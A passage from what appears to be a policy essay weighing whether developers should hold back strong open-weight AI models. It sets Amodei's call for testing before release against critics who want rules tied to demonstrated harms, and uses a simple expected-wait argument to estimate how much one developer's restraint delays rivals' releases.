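The two sides agree more than they appear to. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and the letter's signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They disagree more about what to do when the evidence is unclear. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a defensible rule for scam messages, where banks can learn from early cases, but a poor one for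 pandemics, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

### If other developers publish anyway

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that once strong models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting something comparable. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. Thinking Machines made a similar argument for Inkling, noting that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields.

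This argument is a good one for a model that adds nothing, although many small additions can still create a large risk. It is weaker for the developer of the strongest open model, because nobody else has published an equal yet. Suppose n rivals work independently, each with the same small chance of publishing an equal model on any given day, and each would take 12 months on average. The expected wait for the first release is then 12/n months, so one developer's restraint gains an average of one month with twelve rivals and six months with two. A month can help software makers who are already working on repairs, but it does little for vaccine development.

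Restraint produces a longer delay when more developers join in. If nine of the twelve rivals also hold back, the expected delay is four months. If eleven hold back, it is a year. Since most of the gain comes from the last few to join, a pledge by American companies alone might achieve little, as Stoica suspects. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

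However, rivals' release decisions probably influence one another. If Altman was right in 2022 that publishing a model discourages similar releases, holding one back could encourage them. The quick releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba after gpt-oss suggest that any such effect is weak. Publishing a model can also speed rivals up, because they can study its weights and train them further instead of starting from scratch.

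A developer can't undo a release, so it has good reason to wait when test results are unclear, if someone uses the time to run better tests or repair vulnerable systems. Otherwise, users lose the benefits of the model for a while, and defenders are no better prepared when a rival releases its own model.
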